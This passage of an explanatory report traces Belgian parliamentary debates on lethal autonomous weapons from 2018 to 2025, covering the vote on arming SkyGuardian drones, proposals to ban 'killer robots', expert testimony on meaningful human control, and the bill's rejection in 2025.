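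Theo Francken of N-VA claimed that "dogmatic environmentalists" were holding the Flemish liberals hostage. The liberals governed with the Greens at the time, so coalition pressure is a plausible explanation for the withdrawal. Francken became defence minister in February 2025. He clearly supports arming the SkyGuardians, but those drones have human operators, so this does not establish what he thinks of fully autonomous weapons.

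After the June 2024 election, the defence committee approved a resolution to arm the drones. Five parties were still negotiating the coalition that took office in February 2025. Peter Buysrogge, the N-VA member who had introduced the governing parties' text on killer robots in 2018, wrote the resolution.

| Position in committee | Parties |
|---|---|
| In favour | N-VA, Vooruit, CD&V, MR, Les Engagés, Open Vld, Vlaams Belang |
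| Abstained | PS, Ecolo-Groen |
| Against | PVDA-PTB |

Vooruit, the Flemish socialist party formerly called sp.a, had secured an amendment requiring armed drones to always operate under human control. Its member Axel Weydts then called adoption a "no brainer" and said it would be unwise to let Belgium fall behind its partners and enemies. Leentje Grillaert of CD&V also stressed that human operators must decide on targets. Staf Aerts of Groen, the Flemish Greens, abstained because the text did not take account of his group's amendments. He also warned that drones make it easier to resort to force.

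In The Brussels Times' accounts of the two debates, nobody argued that arming the SkyGuardians would go against the 2018 resolution. The foreign ministry also reads that resolution as not covering drones under human control, with Schelstraete summarising request 2 as covering killer robots and armed drones "that are completely automated". This reading depends on a distinction between human-controlled and fully automated drones, which the Vooruit amendment made explicit. But Buysrogge's drone resolution, like the 2018 text, is a request, so its condition of human control is not a statutory limit on the army.

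### Attempts to write the ban into law

Since 2021 members have tried several times to obtain the national prohibition that the governing parties left out in 2018. Defossé (2021), in *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een internationaal verbodsverdrag op dodelijke autonome wapensystemen*, began with another resolution. De Vriendt and eight other members of Ecolo-Groen signed it with him. They asked the government to:

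1. work for a binding treaty against the production, stockpiling, trade and use of lethal autonomous weapons;
2. negotiate the treaty with like-minded countries outside the CCW if consensus there proved impossible, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions;
3. make sure that any definition covered at least the weapons that decide without human supervision to select and attack people, or targets with people inside;
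4. prepare national rules against the use of fully autonomous weapons and against research and development aimed at building them.

The proposal fixed several weaknesses in the adopted text. It explicitly named production and trade, so the meaning of "ban" would not depend on assurances. Its minimum definition covered autonomous weapons that attack crewed aircraft but did not require a ban on those that intercept incoming missiles. The fourth request reopened the dispute over research, but covered only research intended to produce the weapons. Defossé and his colleagues also cited a 2019 YouGov survey in which 71% of Belgians supported a ban treaty.

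Even if the Chamber had adopted it, it would have been only a request, whereas a separate bill would have changed the law. According to Croix-Rouge de Belgique (2021), that bill sought to ban killer robots by amending the weapons law of 8 June 2006, which regulates economic and individual activities involving weapons.

The defence committee held a hearing on both texts on 10 November 2021. The witnesses included the Belgian Red Cross, PAX, the defence ministry and Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation. *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons* contains Minor's testimony, though its introduction wrongly calls both texts resolution proposals.

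Minor advised the members not to focus on the difference between automatic, automated and autonomous weapons. She started instead with how a weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors collect data, and it applies force when the data match a stored target profile. The operator does not know exactly where, when or against what it will apply force, and has less control the longer the weapon operates and the larger the area it covers.

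This description includes missile defences and some existing loitering munitions, which circle above an area until they find a target. Minor proposed banning only two kinds of these weapons. The first was weapons that target people, because reducing a person to an object for a machine to sense and kill is an affront to dignity. The second was weapons that their operators cannot meaningfully control, for example because machine learning has built target profiles that nobody sufficiently understands. The remaining systems would face limits on area, duration and targets. The bill already aimed at weapons without meaningful human control, and she urged the committee to add the ban on targeting people.

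Her approach works well for the frigate, because the ship could keep its missile defence under strict conditions. It also avoids the loophole that the words "fully automated" left for self-learning weapons. But a legislator would still have to decide how much control is meaningful, which is hardest for systems that react faster than a person can.

A socialist bill on killer robots did not become law before the 2024 election. When Vandenput withdrew the drone resolution from the vote, The Brussels Times already expected the bill to run out of time. The newspaper's *Commission rejects Groen proposal to ban 'killer robots'* later reported that the Vooruit bill had gained broad support in 2024, but that N-VA had asked for a second reading, in which the committee examines a bill again. The Chamber dissolved before it could vote, so the delay stopped the ban without N-VA having to defeat it on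 its merits.

Groen resubmitted the bill while in opposition, and the defence committee rejected it in 2025. Aerts offered to accept amendments, but the members from the five governing parties, which now included Vooruit, did not speak. Christophe Lacroix of the PS supported the bill, while Open Vld and Vlaams Belang said they would vote against it. None of its articles won a majority, so no text remained for a vote on the bill as a whole.

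Kjell Vander Elst of Open Vld argued that a ban would hinder research and development in the defence industry. His objection is hard to reconcile with Hendrik Bogaert's assurance in 2018 that the "ban" in the resolution, which Open Vld had co-signed, covered military research and development. In 2018 the governing parties had mainly wanted to protect civilian and dual-use research, whereas Vander Elst was defending research for weapons manufacturers.

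The Brussels Times noted that the defence industry had developed autonomous weapons since 2018. Opponents of a ban see this as a reason not to restrict Belgian companies, and the war in Ukraine has made falling behind seem more dangerous. Campaigners see the war as a reason for a ban. Løvold mentions reports from 2026 of civilian deaths there linked to autonomous weapons. The campaign could not point to such victims in 2018.

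Aerts complained that the governing parties had not answered either side in the 2025 vote. He accused them of a "next-level silence agreement" and of contempt for parliament. Vander Elst, who opposed the bill, agreed that the majority and opposition should have better exchanges. *The Regulation of War in Times of Artificial Intelligence* (Franssen, Berrendorf and Deprez, 2026), a study of Belgian law, found that Belgium had been active in the international talks but that parliamentary initiatives at home had not substantially changed legislation.
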